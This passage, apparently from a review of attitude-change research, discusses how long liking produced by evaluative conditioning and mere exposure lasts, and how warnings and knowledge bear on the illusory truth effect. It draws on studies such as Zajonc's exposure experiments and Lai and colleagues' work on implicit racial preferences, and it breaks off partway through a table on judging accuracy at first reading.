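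Psychologists distinguish between identity memory, such as remembering that a brand appeared with a photograph of a particular beach, and valence memory, which is remembering only that it appeared with something nice. Ingendahl and colleagues report that valence memory seems to matter more for liking. An advertisement could therefore still affect how much someone likes a brand after they have forgotten everything specific about the advertisement.

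Processing fluency, the leading explanation of why repetition raises belief, has less support as an explanation of evaluative conditioning. In two experiments with 392 people in total, Ingendahl and colleagues asked participants to recall either a few or many of the words that had appeared with a brand before rating it. Recalling many words felt harder, as intended, but did not detectably change the conditioning effect. Participants who found recall easier did show stronger effects, so ease from some other source might still contribute.

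### Whether people must notice the pairing

Petty and Cacioppo put conditioning at the low end of the elaboration continuum, and many psychologists went further and assumed that it works without people noticing. The Leuven results seemed to support this, because students correctly and confidently recognised only 36 per cent of the pairings, and those who recognised more did not show larger effects (the correlation was 0.03). But a correlation based on 32 students is very imprecise, and Hofmann and colleagues, who pooled a much larger set of results, found stronger effects in people who were aware of the pairings.

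For two decades, the best-known evidence for conditioning without awareness came from the surveillance task, which Olson and Fazio introduced in 2001. Participants watch a stream of pictures and words and press a key whenever a particular cartoon creature appears. Among the items they can ignore, one unfamiliar creature always appears beside pleasant words or images and another beside unpleasant ones. Participants later choose which creatures they prefer, then answer questions about what they noticed.

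Moran, Hughes and colleagues (2021) had reason to doubt this evidence. Across 23 earlier studies, the average effect among people classed as unaware was 0.20, but it fell to 0.07 under a model that allowed for missing negative results, and was then not distinguishable from zero. They estimate that the original study had only a 13 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they later found. For *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, they therefore repeated the experiment in 12 laboratories with 1,478 participants, using a preregistered plan and a protocol that Olson and Fazio had approved. Each participant saw 430 brief trials, 40 of which contained the critical pairings.

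The researchers had decided in advance to separate aware from unaware participants in four ways.

| Who counted as aware | Share of participants | Effect in everyone else (g, with 95% interval) | Effect in the aware group (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who described both pairings correctly in their own words (original rule) | 9.2% | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) | 0.30 |
| Those who mentioned any systematic pairing in their own words | 31.9% | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13) | 0.33 |
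| Those who agreed, when asked directly, that such pairings had occurred | 48.9% | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.13) | 0.24 |
| Those who agreed and also identified the right creatures | 28.3% | 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) | 0.37 |

The experiment replicated under the original scoring rule but not under the other three. The four estimates did not differ reliably from one another (p = 0.43), and they come largely from the same people, so they do not show that stricter scoring makes the effect disappear. Even on the most generous scoring, any effect among unaware participants is unlikely to exceed 0.2, and it may be zero. A laboratory testing 150 people would have at most a 31 per cent chance of detecting it.

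No scoring rule reliably identifies which participants were unaware of the pairings. The original rule counts a participant as unaware if she noticed only one pairing, or noticed both but didn't write it down, which inflates the effect found in supposedly unaware participants. Direct questions can lead researchers to exclude someone who really was unaware, because a participant who has come to like a creature without knowing why may guess from her liking that it appeared with pleasant things. All the questions also come at the end, when a participant may have forgotten a pairing she noticed earlier.

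Stahl (2025), in *Evaluative conditioning for 'remember', 'intuition', and 'guess' pairing memory judgments*, takes a middle position based on three studies that distinguished between kinds of memory. Conditioning was strongest when participants felt they remembered the pairing, weaker when they had only a gut feeling about it, and absent when they were guessing. The gut feelings were right more often than chance. Some apparently unconscious conditioning may therefore have come from weak memories that people do not experience as memories.

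Even if conditioning usually requires people to notice the pairing, it can still be a low-elaboration effect. A viewer may know that an advertisement shows a beer next to a sunset without considering whether the sunset is a reason to buy the beer. The dispute over awareness matters more for persistence, because liking that depends on remembering the pairing should weaken as that memory fades.

### Follow-ups after days, weeks and months

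At the two-month follow-up in Leuven, each student rated 36 photographs, half of them new. About half of the students did this in a different room. The gap in ratings between faces with liked partners and faces with disliked partners was 28.9 points. After subtracting the gap that existed at the start, roughly 93 per cent of the change produced by pairing remained. Changing the room made no difference to the ratings.

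The students were mostly unaware of these changes. When Baeyens and colleagues asked them whether their opinion of each face had changed since the first session, the students answered "no" for 76 per cent of the faces with liked partners, although their ratings of those faces had risen by 13 points on average. They also answered "no" for 69 per cent of the faces with disliked partners, although their ratings of those faces had fallen by 8 points. None of the students who reported a change attributed it to the pairings.

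A single experiment with 31 people at follow-up is weak evidence, and two features of it may have helped the liking to last. The students had rated the faces three times in the first session, and stating an attitude repeatedly can strengthen it. They also remembered the photographs very well, recognising on average more than 17 of the 18 old faces, so the experiment cannot show whether the liking would have lasted after they forgot them.

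Förderer and Unkelbach (2013), in *On the Stability of Evaluative Conditioning Effects*, addressed both points over a shorter period. They varied whether participants evaluated the CSs straight after the pairings, which made no difference to how stable the liking was. The effects held steady for a week on direct and indirect measures, even though memory for the pairings declined significantly. Grossman and Till (1998) detected conditioned attitudes to brands for up to three weeks.

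In the one-week results, liking depended on whether participants remembered if the US was pleasant or unpleasant, but not on whether they could identify it. That fits poorly with the idea that a feeling attaches to the CS and then needs no support from memory.

Gast, De Houwer and De Schryver (2012), in *Evaluative conditioning can be modulated by memory of the CS–US pairings*, separated the pairings from the ratings by nine or ten days and tested memory in both sessions. Participants showed conditioning to the extent that they remembered the pairings at the time of rating. Their memory at the time of learning did not help predict the effect beyond that. Ingendahl and colleagues also cite a 2012 study in which the effect was smaller after a longer interval.

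These are correlations, and liking can influence answers about memory as well as the reverse. A participant who finds a nonsense word pleasant may infer that it was paired with something pleasant. An experiment with 52 students in Cologne addressed this problem by manipulating memory. The students studied nonsense words paired with pleasant or unpleasant nouns, and after each block they were told either to keep remembering the pairs or to forget them. In ratings collected immediately afterwards, the conditioning effect was about half as large for the pairs they had been told to forget. By the end of the session, the instruction no longer affected liking, although it still had a small effect on recall. Memory therefore seems to cause some of the liking, but this experiment supports that claim only for judgements made within minutes.

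Even if liking depends on memory, it could have held steady for a week while memory declined. People may have mostly forgotten the particular US, while enough of them kept the sense of "something nice" to support the average. Liking may also have declined slightly in an experiment too small to detect the change. In either case, a week is a short period for testing whether liking lasts.

### When people already have an attitude

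In all of these follow-ups, people acquired an attitude towards something that had meant little or nothing to them. In *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016) examined a harder case, implicit preferences for White over Black people. They tested how long reductions in these preferences lasted, using nine brief procedures that had produced such reductions in earlier research. Their two studies included 6,321 non-Black students in total.

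Two of the procedures used conditioning. In one, participants saw 20 Black faces with positive words and 20 White faces with negative words, for a second each, while sorting the faces by race and memorising the words. In the other, they pressed the space bar whenever a Black face appeared with a good word, did nothing when one appeared with a bad word, and counted the good pairings.

The researchers measured preferences with the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort faces and words with two keys. People who respond faster when White faces share a key with good words than when Black faces do are scored as having an implicit preference for White people. Participants took the test right after the procedure and again an average of 3.3 days later in the first study and 1.9 days later in the second. The table also includes the most effective of the other genuine procedures, a vivid story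 in which a White man attacks the reader and a Black man comes to the rescue.

| Procedure | Reduction at once (d, with 95% interval) | Reduction at follow-up (d, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising words beside faces | 0.15 (0.04 to 0.26) | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.13) |
| Responding to good pairings | 0.26 (0.14 to 0.37) | 0.09 (−0.03 to 0.21) |
| Vivid story | 0.52 (0.40 to 0.63) | 0.07 (−0.05 to 0.18) |

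These figures leave it uncertain how quickly the effects of the conditioning procedures alone faded, because both effects were small to begin with and the second interval is wide enough to include most of the original reduction. The vivid story's effect was medium-sized at first and nearly all of it disappeared, which makes general fading much more credible. People who returned sooner did not retain more than people who returned later, so Lai and colleagues concluded that the effects had gone within a day or so. Neither conditioning procedure had a detectable effect on participants' stated racial preferences in either session.

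Several differences could explain why the Leuven students kept their new preferences and these students did not. The Leuven students knew nothing about the strangers whose faces they saw, whereas the American and Canadian students had encountered ideas about race since childhood and continued to encounter them after the experiment. The Leuven students also saw each pair ten times and rated those same faces, while Lai and colleagues tried to shift the evaluation of whole groups of people. The two experiments also measured different things. Implicit scores vary a good deal from one session to the next (the correlations here were about 0.25), and a briefly pleasant association may change them without producing a lasting change in attitude.

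Conditioning effects also fade for attitudes other than racial preferences. *Evaluative conditioning interventions*, a 2025 review, covers attempts to change evaluations that people already had, usually to change an unwanted behaviour. It reports an average effect of g = 0.21 across 505 results from 23,845 participants, less than half the figure that Hofmann and colleagues obtained. The effects were larger on immediate measures than on delayed ones. Long-term evidence on implicit attitudes is scarce. Lai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 585 experiments, of which only 22 followed participants beyond one session. Nine of those found lasting change, including a 2006 conditioning study, while seven found none and six had mixed results.

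A persistence test would therefore detect conditioning that shifts an established attitude, since the shift tends to be small and brief, but it could easily misclassify a conditioned liking for a new brand or an unknown politician as the product of thought.

### Three ways to undo the effect

Suppose a coffee company shows its brand beside a popular actor until viewers like the coffee more. Someone trying to reverse this could show the coffee without the actor (extinction), show it beside something unpleasant (counterconditioning), or give viewers a reason to dislike the actor (US revaluation).

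Extinction happens by default once a campaign ends, because people keep seeing the coffee in the cupboard without the actor. It reduces the acquired liking surprisingly little. In the Leuven experiment, showing the faces alone five or ten times reduced the gap between ratings of faces with liked and disliked partners only from 30.5 to 29.1 points. The students might have been repeating their earlier ratings from memory, but this is hard to believe of the ratings they gave two months later. Across the wider literature, Hofmann and colleagues found smaller effects after extinction than before it. Hughes, Mattavelli and colleagues (2020), in *The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning*, add that the remaining effects are still substantial.

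*A Memory-Based Judgment Account of Expectancy-Liking Dissociations in Evaluative Conditioning* (2019) describes participants who learn during extinction, when the CS appears alone, to stop expecting the US, but who still like or dislike the CS. Associative theorists can take this as a sign that liking and expecting are separate kinds of learning. A simpler explanation is that people use different memories for the two judgments. They should rely on the most recent trials to predict what will happen next, but may draw on everything they remember about the CS, including the early pairings, to judge how much they like it.

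Counterconditioning works better in the ordinary version of EC. Hughes and colleagues summarise earlier work in which people's ratings of a stimulus follow its first partner after the first phase and its new partner after the second. In their own seven preregistered studies, with 1,071 participants, preferences that people acquired through their own actions generally resisted both extinction and counterconditioning. Participants learned, for instance, that pressing one key when they saw appetising food made one brand name appear, and that pressing another key when they saw disgusting food produced a different brand name. Removing the brand names from these sequences did not consistently remove the preferences, though swapping the appetising and disgusting food changed them in one experiment.

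US revaluation offers a way to find out what the liking rests on. If viewers like the coffee because it reminds them of the actor, a scandal about the actor should hurt the coffee as well. If the pleasant feeling has attached itself to the coffee, the scandal should make no difference. Sweldens, van Osselaer and Janiszewski (2010), in *Evaluative Conditioning Procedures and the Resilience of Conditioned Brand Attitudes*, found that both can happen, depending on how the pairings look:

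- Showing a brand repeatedly with the same pleasant stimulus creates a memory link between the two. They call this indirect attitude change, and it is vulnerable when people change their minds about the stimulus.
- Showing a brand at the same moment as a variety of pleasant stimuli transfers the feeling to the brand itself. This direct attitude change withstands revaluation much better.

Direct change also held up better when later information interfered with it, as happens when people see many advertisements in a row, and when people suspected that someone was trying to influence them. A campaign that pairs its product with many different pleasant images therefore has an advantage over one that depends on a single celebrity. Its effect may be smaller, though. Stahl and Unkelbach (2009) found weaker conditioning when a CS appeared with several USs than when it always appeared with the same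 one.

These results complicate the idea that an attitude's resistance to change shows it is well supported. If someone likes the coffee because she associates it with an admirable actor, a new fact about the actor can undermine that liking. Liking that came from dozens of unrelated pleasant pictures is hard to shift partly because it has no comparable basis for a new fact to overturn.

### From the laboratory to daily life

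Pairings are common outside the laboratory. People meet strangers in the company of friends, hear songs at parties and see politicians in front of flags. But *Evaluative Conditioning* (Moran, Nudler and Bar-Anan, 2023), a review of the field, lists the effect's relevance to everyday life among the most important open questions.

Laboratory conditions favour the effect. Researchers choose items that are new and neutral to the participants, show them on a screen with few distractions, and pair each CS only with pleasant stimuli or only with unpleasant ones. A real product may appear in a charming advertisement one day and in a news report about a recall the next. But most experiments last less than an hour, whereas a brand can repeat its pairings for years. Laboratory results could therefore overstate the effect of one advertisement and understate that of a long campaign.

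The 2025 review of interventions comes closest to testing conditioning on attitudes that matter to people, and its average effect of 0.21 may be too high, because there were some signs of publication bias. The effects were larger on attitudes and behaviour than on stated intentions. They were also larger on implicit measures than on direct ratings, the reverse of the pattern Hofmann and colleagues reported. A plausible reason is that people have settled opinions about smoking or snacks, which they will state whatever they have just seen on a screen, but have none about a nonsense word. *Evaluative conditioning interventions* concludes that conditioning is minimally efficient at changing attitudes and behaviour, and calls for field studies.

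Some applications have been studied very little. Uram (2026), in *Evaluative conditioning of attitudes towards nutrition*, looked for studies that had tried to change attitudes to food by pairing it with images of body shapes. Of 162 records, three met the review's criteria. Uram sees some promise in the method for nutrition education but wants more research on whether it works, whether the changes last and whether using it is ethical.

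## Mere exposure: liking acquired from repeated contact

The students in the Leuven conditioning experiment came to like the control faces slightly more, although those faces had appeared only with other neutral ones. This effect can seldom be seen on its own in advertising, because advertisers put their products next to attractive things, and a viewer who comes to like a product may be responding to those things or just to seeing the product again.

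Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that repeated exposure to something is enough to make people like it more. He defined mere exposure as any condition that makes a thing accessible to perception. The exposure doesn't need to come with a reward, an argument or something pleasant. Psychologists have since published hundreds of studies of the effect and know a good deal about when it appears, but very little about how long it lasts.

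### Zajonc's experiments

Zajonc began with word counts from a large sample of printed English, in which "happiness" occurred 761 times and "unhappiness" 49 times. He gave 100 students 154 pairs of opposites and asked which word in each pair had the more favourable meaning. In all but 28 pairs, most students chose the more common word. But this correlation doesn't show that seeing something often makes people like it, because the influence could run the other way. For example, people may grow many roses because they already like them.

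Zajonc therefore controlled the amount of exposure himself. In the experiment closest to everyday liking, 72 University of Michigan students looked at yearbook photographs of men graduating from another university, believing that the study was about visual memory. Each student saw two of the 12 photographs once, two twice, two five times, two 10 times and two 25 times, and never saw the remaining two. The 86 showings were in random order and lasted about two seconds each. As in the experiments on repeated claims, he rotated the items, so that every face appeared 25 times for some students and not at all for others. The students then rated all 12 men on a scale from 0 to 6 for how much they might like them.

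Two companion experiments used the same design with different materials. In one, students read aloud nonsense words that they took for Turkish. In the other, they looked at invented characters that resembled Chinese. Zajonc then told them that the words or characters were adjectives and asked them to guess how good or bad each one's meaning was. Students might have rated the nonsense words more favorably simply because repetition made them easier to pronounce, but that could not explain the ratings of the characters, which nobody could pronounce.

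| Material | Never shown | After 25 showings | Rise | Items that showed the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words | 2.56 | 3.61 | 1.05 | 12 of 12 |
| Chinese-like characters | 2.67 | 3.78 | 1.11 | 11 of 12 |
| Photographs of men | 2.79 | 3.61 | 0.82 | 9 of 12 |

Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of showings, as belief in a claim does when it is repeated, so going from one showing to 10 adds about as much as going from 10 to 100. Zajonc used this to explain why two other researchers had found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words. If someone has already read a word 1,000 times, ten more readings should raise its rating less than 1/200 as much as going from one reading to ten. The same reasoning suggests that seeing a famous brand again does little to increase people's liking for it.

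Curiosity seems to contradict the hypothesis, since people and animals often turn towards new things rather than familiar ones. Zajonc replied that an animal may inspect a new object because it could be dangerous. He cited work by Harrison, who measured exploration in one group of people and liking in another. The items the first group explored most tended to be the ones the second group liked least, with correlations between −0.60 and −0.69.

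### Why contact might produce liking

Zajonc's own explanation was that people learn a thing is safe. He described how a young raven that meets a strange object, such as a camera or an old bottle, flies up to a perch and stares at the object for hours before slowly approaching it. If nothing bad happens the first time, the fear is weaker the next time, and the animal's attitude to the object improves.

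To look for something similar in people, he measured changes in their skin conductance, a sign of arousal, as nonsense words appeared on a screen. The reactions shrank with repetition and levelled off after seven or eight showings. A word that first appeared on the 67th trial still produced as strong a reaction as other words had on their first showing, so people were not just getting used to the session. But arousal can also reflect surprise or interest, so these results do not show that people were afraid of the words.

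Fading fear also seems to explain less than half of the rise in Zajonc's ratings. Unseen items scored slightly below the neutral point of 3, as expected if people are a little wary of new things. Losing that wariness would raise the ratings only to 3, but they went higher. In the version of the account in *Cardiovascular change during encoding predicts the nonconscious mere exposure effect* (2014), the easing of fear is itself pleasant, which would explain the rest of the rise.

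Other explanations rely on processing fluency, or how easily people process something, which also helps explain why they believe repeated claims. In one version, ease is pleasant in itself, so people like things more when they are easy to perceive. In the other, called misattribution, people notice the ease only when they answer a question, and they attribute it to whatever the question is about. They take the ease of seeing a shape for liking if asked how much they like it, or for brightness if asked how bright it is. Some researchers conclude that repetition does not change what people like until they are asked about it.

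According to propositional accounts, people notice that something appears often and infer something good about it, for example that it is harmless. In *Mere Exposure Effects on Implicit Stimulus Evaluation*, Van Dessel, Mertens and colleagues cite their earlier finding that telling people how often certain items would appear could change implicit evaluations of those items, even if the items were never shown.

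Van Dessel and colleagues compared these ideas in three online experiments that recruited 3,623 people. Participants watched nonsense words or invented food brands appear for a second at a time. One item appeared up to 12 times and another rarely or never. In the second experiment, everybody took an implicit test before rating anything. Those who took the Implicit Association Test still favoured the more frequent word, which is hard to explain if liking arises only when people are asked how much they like something. The test also showed both words dozens of times, which should have made them about equally easy to process, yet the preference remained.

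The effect was reliable only among people who correctly remembered which item had appeared more often, as a propositional account would predict. But nobody manipulated memory in these experiments, so liking may have influenced what people reported remembering, as it can in conditioning studies. When Van Dessel and colleagues pooled their results from implicit measures, the effect did not clearly differ between people who thought both items had appeared equally often and those who remembered correctly.

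The effects were also very small. On a nine-point scale, people rated the more frequent item higher by 0.13 points on average in the first two experiments and by 0.09 in the third. Dividing these averages by the standard deviation of the individual differences gives 0.07 and 0.05. The Implicit Association Test showed somewhat larger effects, of 0.15 and 0.18, and another implicit measure showed none.

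Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, question whether the effect comes from contact alone. In most experiments, a frequent item appears among less frequent ones, so it stands out. They compared earlier experiments in which people had seen Chinese characters nine times and rated them from −3 to +3. The average rating was 0.77 when other characters in the series appeared three times, 0.20 when others appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when others appeared 243 times. These experiments also differed in other ways, so Mrkva and Van Boven varied relative and absolute exposure separately in a new experiment. Items shown nine times were better liked when the other items appeared less often. The absolute number of showings had no significant effect.

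Salience should also make evaluations more extreme, so repetition should increase liking for pleasant and neutral things more than for unpleasant ones. The evidence is mixed. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor’s initial pleasantness*, had people smell the same odours in several sessions. Neutral and mildly pleasant odours became more pleasant, while unpleasant and very pleasant ones did not change. Zajonc, Markus and Wilson, in *Exposure Effects and Associative Learning*, found that repetition improved responses even to things people had disliked at first, unless something negative accompanied every showing. The two results may be compatible, because a bad smell is unpleasant each time and so every repetition may be a negative pairing.

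### How repetition wears out

Zajonc's curves were still rising at 25 showings, but he asked whether there might be a point beyond which attitudes turn negative. Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of the first two decades of research found that the maximum number of showings influences the size of the effect. In 2017, Montoya and colleagues fitted 268 curves from 81 articles and found an inverted U, in which liking first rises with repetition and then falls. The simplest equation with this shape is:

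liking = a + b × n − c × n²

Here n is the number of showings, a is liking before the first showing, and b and c are positive numbers. Liking peaks at b/(2c) showings and returns to its starting level at twice that number. With invented values of 0.08 for b and 0.002 for c, the first ten showings add 0.6 points and the next ten add only 0.2, bringing liking to its peak. Another twenty showings remove the whole gain. The equation becomes implausible at much higher numbers of showings, because it predicts that liking keeps falling without limit.

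The number of showings at which liking peaks varies with the material and the setting, but Van Dessel and colleagues note that the effect often starts to shrink after about 10 to 20. In their third experiment, ten extra showings made no detectable difference. Among people who correctly remembered how often the brands had appeared, a brand seen twice scored 0.19 points higher than an unseen one, and a brand seen 12 times scored 0.15 points higher.

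A common explanation for the downturn is boredom. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* summarises the two-factor model, in which people first come to like a thing as they learn that it is no threat, and then get bored of it. People learn simple things faster, so they may also get bored of them sooner. That could explain why three brand logos on a screen lost their appeal sooner than Zajonc's mixture of faces.

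Montoya and colleagues found the inverted U for every kind of visual material but not for sounds. People can still tire of sounds, however. Zajonc describes an unpublished 1953 study in which listeners disliked unfamiliar rhythms at first, came to like them, and grew indifferent as the repetitions continued. In a study from the 1920s, two psychologists played records to students once a week for 25 weeks. The students came to like the classical records more, but their liking for the jazz records did not change. A week between hearings may be long enough to prevent boredom.

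Spacing also matters within a single session. *When twice is better than once* found that repeated items became more likeable only if other items came between the showings. A campaign that uses repetition to make people like something should therefore choose something that is new to them and not unpleasant, and show it a modest number of times among other things. If Mrkva and Van Boven are right, its success also depends on how often people see its rivals. Buying five times as many showings in the same week could easily work less well than keeping to the original number.

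Salience cannot be the whole explanation, however. Mrkva and Van Boven point out that Bornstein found a moderate effect when experimenters mixed several items in one series and no significant effect when they showed each item in its own series. But Montoya and colleagues later found the inverted U under both arrangements, even though no other item competes for attention in the second.

### When the effect fails to appear

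*Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often* (Young, 2022) describes four experiments by Chow and colleagues at Vanderbilt University. The team hoped to use mere exposure to help older people settle into care homes, by showing new residents photographs of the staff and other residents. They first tested whether the effect was stronger in older people. Each experiment included 50 adults aged 18 to 35 and 50 aged about 65 to 80. Participants saw 24 faces varying numbers of times and identified each person's gender at every showing. Five to ten minutes later, they rated those faces and 24 new ones.

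Repetition made no difference to liking in either age group, and the statistical tests gave substantial evidence of no effect. Participants did prefer younger faces to older ones, so the ratings could detect a preference. The researchers suggest that people may be reluctant to say they like or dislike a stranger based on their face. They also raise the possibility of a "decline effect", in which a finding shrinks as later researchers test it on more varied groups.

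Other studies have also failed to find an effect. Kirby (2014), in *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*, lists five papers from 1985 to 2009 that reported failures to find an expected effect, and suspects that others remain unpublished. Kirby also shows how much "mere" exposure varies between laboratories. Some experimenters only ask people to watch the screen, some tell them to memorise the items, and others give them a task that draws their attention elsewhere.

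Kirby and Greenwald, in *Mental ownership*, tested whether people come to prefer letters they keep in mind over letters they see equally often. Students had to remember four letters, such as G, J, F and C, and press the space bar whenever one appeared. Four other letters required no response. Each letter appeared nine times. On an implicit test, students strongly preferred the letters they had kept in mind (d = 1.07). To check whether the key press caused this preference, a second experiment had half of its 350 students press the bar for the other letters instead. Students still preferred the letters they had kept in mind, both on the implicit test (d = 0.84) and when choosing directly between letters (d = 0.34).

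Both sets of letters had equal exposure, so these large effects came from what the students did mentally with the letters. The results fit poorly with the misattribution account, which implies that exposure should have less effect when people remember the items well. They also suggest that rehearsal contributed to some classic results, since participants who believe a study is about visual memory may well try to memorise the pictures. Silently rehearsing four letters takes effort, but it is not elaboration in Petty and Cacioppo's sense, because it involves no thought about whether the letters deserve to be liked.

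Some psychologists have argued that exposure works even when people do not consciously see the item. The usual method is to flash a picture for a few thousandths of a second and then cover it with a pattern. *Exposure Is Not Enough* reports that this method has given mixed results, with awareness sometimes strengthening the effect and sometimes weakening it. It also reports that keeping pictures out of awareness by other means can abolish the effect. Van Dessel and colleagues re-examined three papers that had combined hidden pictures with implicit tests and found only one result with strong statistical support.

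### From minutes to weeks

A delay of some minutes between the last showing and the rating tests whether the effect needs time to appear, but testing whether it persists requires a delay of days or weeks.

Bornstein's meta-analysis lists delay among the conditions that change the size of the effect, and several researchers have thought that delay strengthens it. The effect tends to be weak for paintings. According to *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, the psychologist Stang pointed out that most of the studies had left no gap between the first and second viewing.

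But *Learning mediates the exposure-attraction relationship* (Stang, Faranda and Tantillo, 1977) found no difference between ratings made immediately and ratings made after a pause. The 36 students saw nonsense syllables different numbers of times. Some rated them immediately, and others first did a task meant to help or hinder silent rehearsal. Ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of showings in every condition. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from waiting, but it shows that the effect can appear without a delay.

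Even if a pause did increase the effect, that would not show that the liking lasts. Suppose, with invented figures, that familiarity adds 0.6 points to a rating straight after the showings and boredom subtracts 0.4, so the measured rise is 0.2. By the next day familiarity adds only 0.5, but the boredom has gone, so the measured rise is 0.5. The effect appears to have more than doubled, although the part due to familiarity has already begun to fade.

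The evidence on longer intervals is very thin. Zajonc describes a 1937 study in which Maslow showed a class 15 paintings by great masters on four successive days. Six days after the last showing, he mixed them with 15 unfamiliar paintings by the same artists, and the class liked the familiar ones more. The students had also met in the same room and sat in the same chairs throughout the programme, and when Maslow asked at the end whether anyone wanted to change seats, nobody did. Zajonc was cautious about all the research from this period because the experimenter was often the students' own teacher and sometimes gave his opinion first, and students often answered aloud in front of one another.

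Stafford and Grimes (2012) ran a better test in an introductory psychology course. As Kirby describes it, they put brand logos in the upper right corner of their lecture slides. The logos came from products that had never gone on sale, so the students could not have seen them elsewhere. Some weeks later, more than 200 students compared these logos with similar ones they had not seen. They preferred the logos from the slides even when they did not recognise them, though the preference was stronger when they did.

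This is the best sign that liking from mere exposure can last for weeks, and it comes from a setting where people had something else to attend to. But it doesn't show how much of the original effect remained, because nobody measured the students' liking soon after the lectures. Maslow's study also lacks an early measurement. A single late test can't distinguish a large preference that has nearly vanished from a small one that never changed.

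The evidence is firmer for repetition and conditioning, because researchers have measured each effect in the same people both immediately and at least a month later. No comparable figure is available for mere exposure, so any estimate of how much of the effect remains after a month would be a guess.

Explanations of the mere exposure effect suggest different answers about how long the liking lasts. If people like an item because it is easy to process, the liking should fade as that ease fades and return quickly when they see the item again. If they have learned that the item is harmless, the liking might last until it harms them. If the liking depends on the item standing out from its competitors, it could disappear the same afternoon, when people see other logos outside the experiment. Researchers could test these possibilities by showing participants many new items once, having them rate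 a different subset after an hour, a week and a month, and changing the surrounding items for half of the participants.

In daily life, liking that began with exposure could last for years because new encounters keep renewing it, even if no single encounter has a lasting effect. Zajonc made a similar point about food in *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1965), an earlier version of his paper. He observed that Americans grow a lot of corn because they like it, and probably like it partly because they see so much of it. Many Europeans, who seldom saw corn, shuddered at the thought of eating it. Tastes and production can sustain each other for generations. A survey that found Americans still fond of corn after ten years would not show how long they would go on liking it if they stopped seeing it.

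## What warnings, knowledge and reflection do to these effects

Whether a liking survives reflection depends on how people respond when they learn what caused it. Suppose Americans who like corn learned that they like it partly because they have seen so much of it. Some might go on liking it, and others might decide they had never liked it much.

Psychologists have rarely tested directly whether an existing change in attitude or belief survives reflection. They have tested several related interventions, mostly on repeated claims, and some work well. But the most effective ones act before the change happens, so tests of them provide little evidence on this question.

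### Which interventions count as reflection

A reader may already know whether a repeated claim is true. If she doesn't, an experimenter can warn her, ask her to judge the claim's accuracy when she first reads it, or ask her to reconsider it later. These interventions differ in when they happen and in whether the reader learns what is influencing her.

| Intervention | When it acts | Does the person know what caused the change? |
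|---|---|---|
| Knowing the relevant fact | Before the claim appears | No |
| Judging accuracy on first reading | While the claim is new | No |
| Warning | Before the first reading or before a later judgement | Only if the warning explains the bias |
| Thinking again | After the change has happened | Only if somebody explains the cause or the person works it out |

A test of whether a change survives reflection requires that the change already exist and that the person know what caused it. Prior knowledge doesn't meet this standard, because someone can use it to reject a false claim about leopards without wondering why the claim sounded familiar. Judging a claim's accuracy early makes people think about its merits, but this prevents the change, so it can't show whether they could have undone it. A warning comes close to the standard if people receive it after exposure and it explains the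 bias. Thinking again meets the standard only if the person also learns the cause.

### Knowing the facts

In 2015, Fazio and colleagues found that repetition raised belief in statements about facts that most participants knew, as well as in statements about facts they didn't know. The study tested whether repetition raises belief only when people are unsure if a claim is true, as researchers had long assumed, according to *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025).

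*An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, 2020) gives figures for the same pattern. Students at Duke University rated how interesting 100 statements were, then rated how true these and 100 new statements were. A multiple-choice quiz at the end identified which facts each student knew. When a falsehood contradicted a fact the student knew, such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard" for someone who knew about cheetahs, repetition raised its average truth rating from 2.66 to 2.95 on a six-point scale (d = 0.43). When the student did not know the fact, repetition raised the average from 3.93 to 4.07 (d = 0.38).

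Knowledge made the students much more sceptical overall, but it did not reduce the gain from repetition. Repetition made the known falsehoods seem less clearly false, but it did not persuade most students that they were true, and the average of 2.95 was still on the "false" side of the scale.

Fazio and colleagues explained their result with a model in which fluency comes first. On this model, people search their memory for a relevant fact only if the ease of reading has not already led them to answer "true". In the rival model, people search their memory first and fall back on fluency only if they find nothing. Let K be the chance of finding the relevant fact, F the chance that fluency settles the matter, and G the chance that a guess comes out as "true". The chance of calling a false statement true is then:

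knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose, with invented figures, that K is 0.9, G is 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.2. If people consult their knowledge first, repetition raises the chance of a wrong answer from 5.5 to 6 per cent. If they rely on fluency first, the chance rises from 14.5 to 24 per cent. The models' predictions therefore differ greatly for statements that people can easily recognise as false.

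In *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, revised versions of the two models fitted older data about equally well, but two new experiments with 324 people favoured the model in which knowledge comes first. One experiment included statements that almost anybody could see were false. Repetition raised belief in these by d = 0.17, compared with 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for true statements.

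In the other experiment, people received a hint before each statement. For example, the helpful hint before a statement about aircraft without engines was that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. Helpful hints made people better at telling true statements from false ones but did not shrink the effect of repetition. This result fits poorly with the favoured model, under which easier access to the facts should have made people rely less on fluency. Very clear knowledge seems to protect people partly, but easy access to the relevant fact may not protect them at all.

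Whether knowledge protects people from the truth effect may also depend on age. *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability* (Calio, Nadarevic and Musch, 2025) describes a 2017 study by Brashier and colleagues in which knowledge tended to protect older adults but not younger ones. Brashier's team suspected that young adults have the knowledge but need a prompt to use it.

### Judging accuracy on first reading

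To provide that nudge, Brashier and colleagues asked some participants to rate each statement for truth when they first saw it, and others to rate it for interest. Both groups then judged the truth of repeated and new statements. The table shows how much truer both groups rated repeated falsehoods than new ones.

| Experiment | Known facts, after interest ratings | Known facts, after truth ratings | Unknown facts, after interest ratings | Unknown facts, after truth ratings |
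|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (103 online workers, six-point scale) | 0.16 | −0.05 | – | – |
| 2 (99 students, percentage judged true) | 10 | −3 | 12 | 5 |
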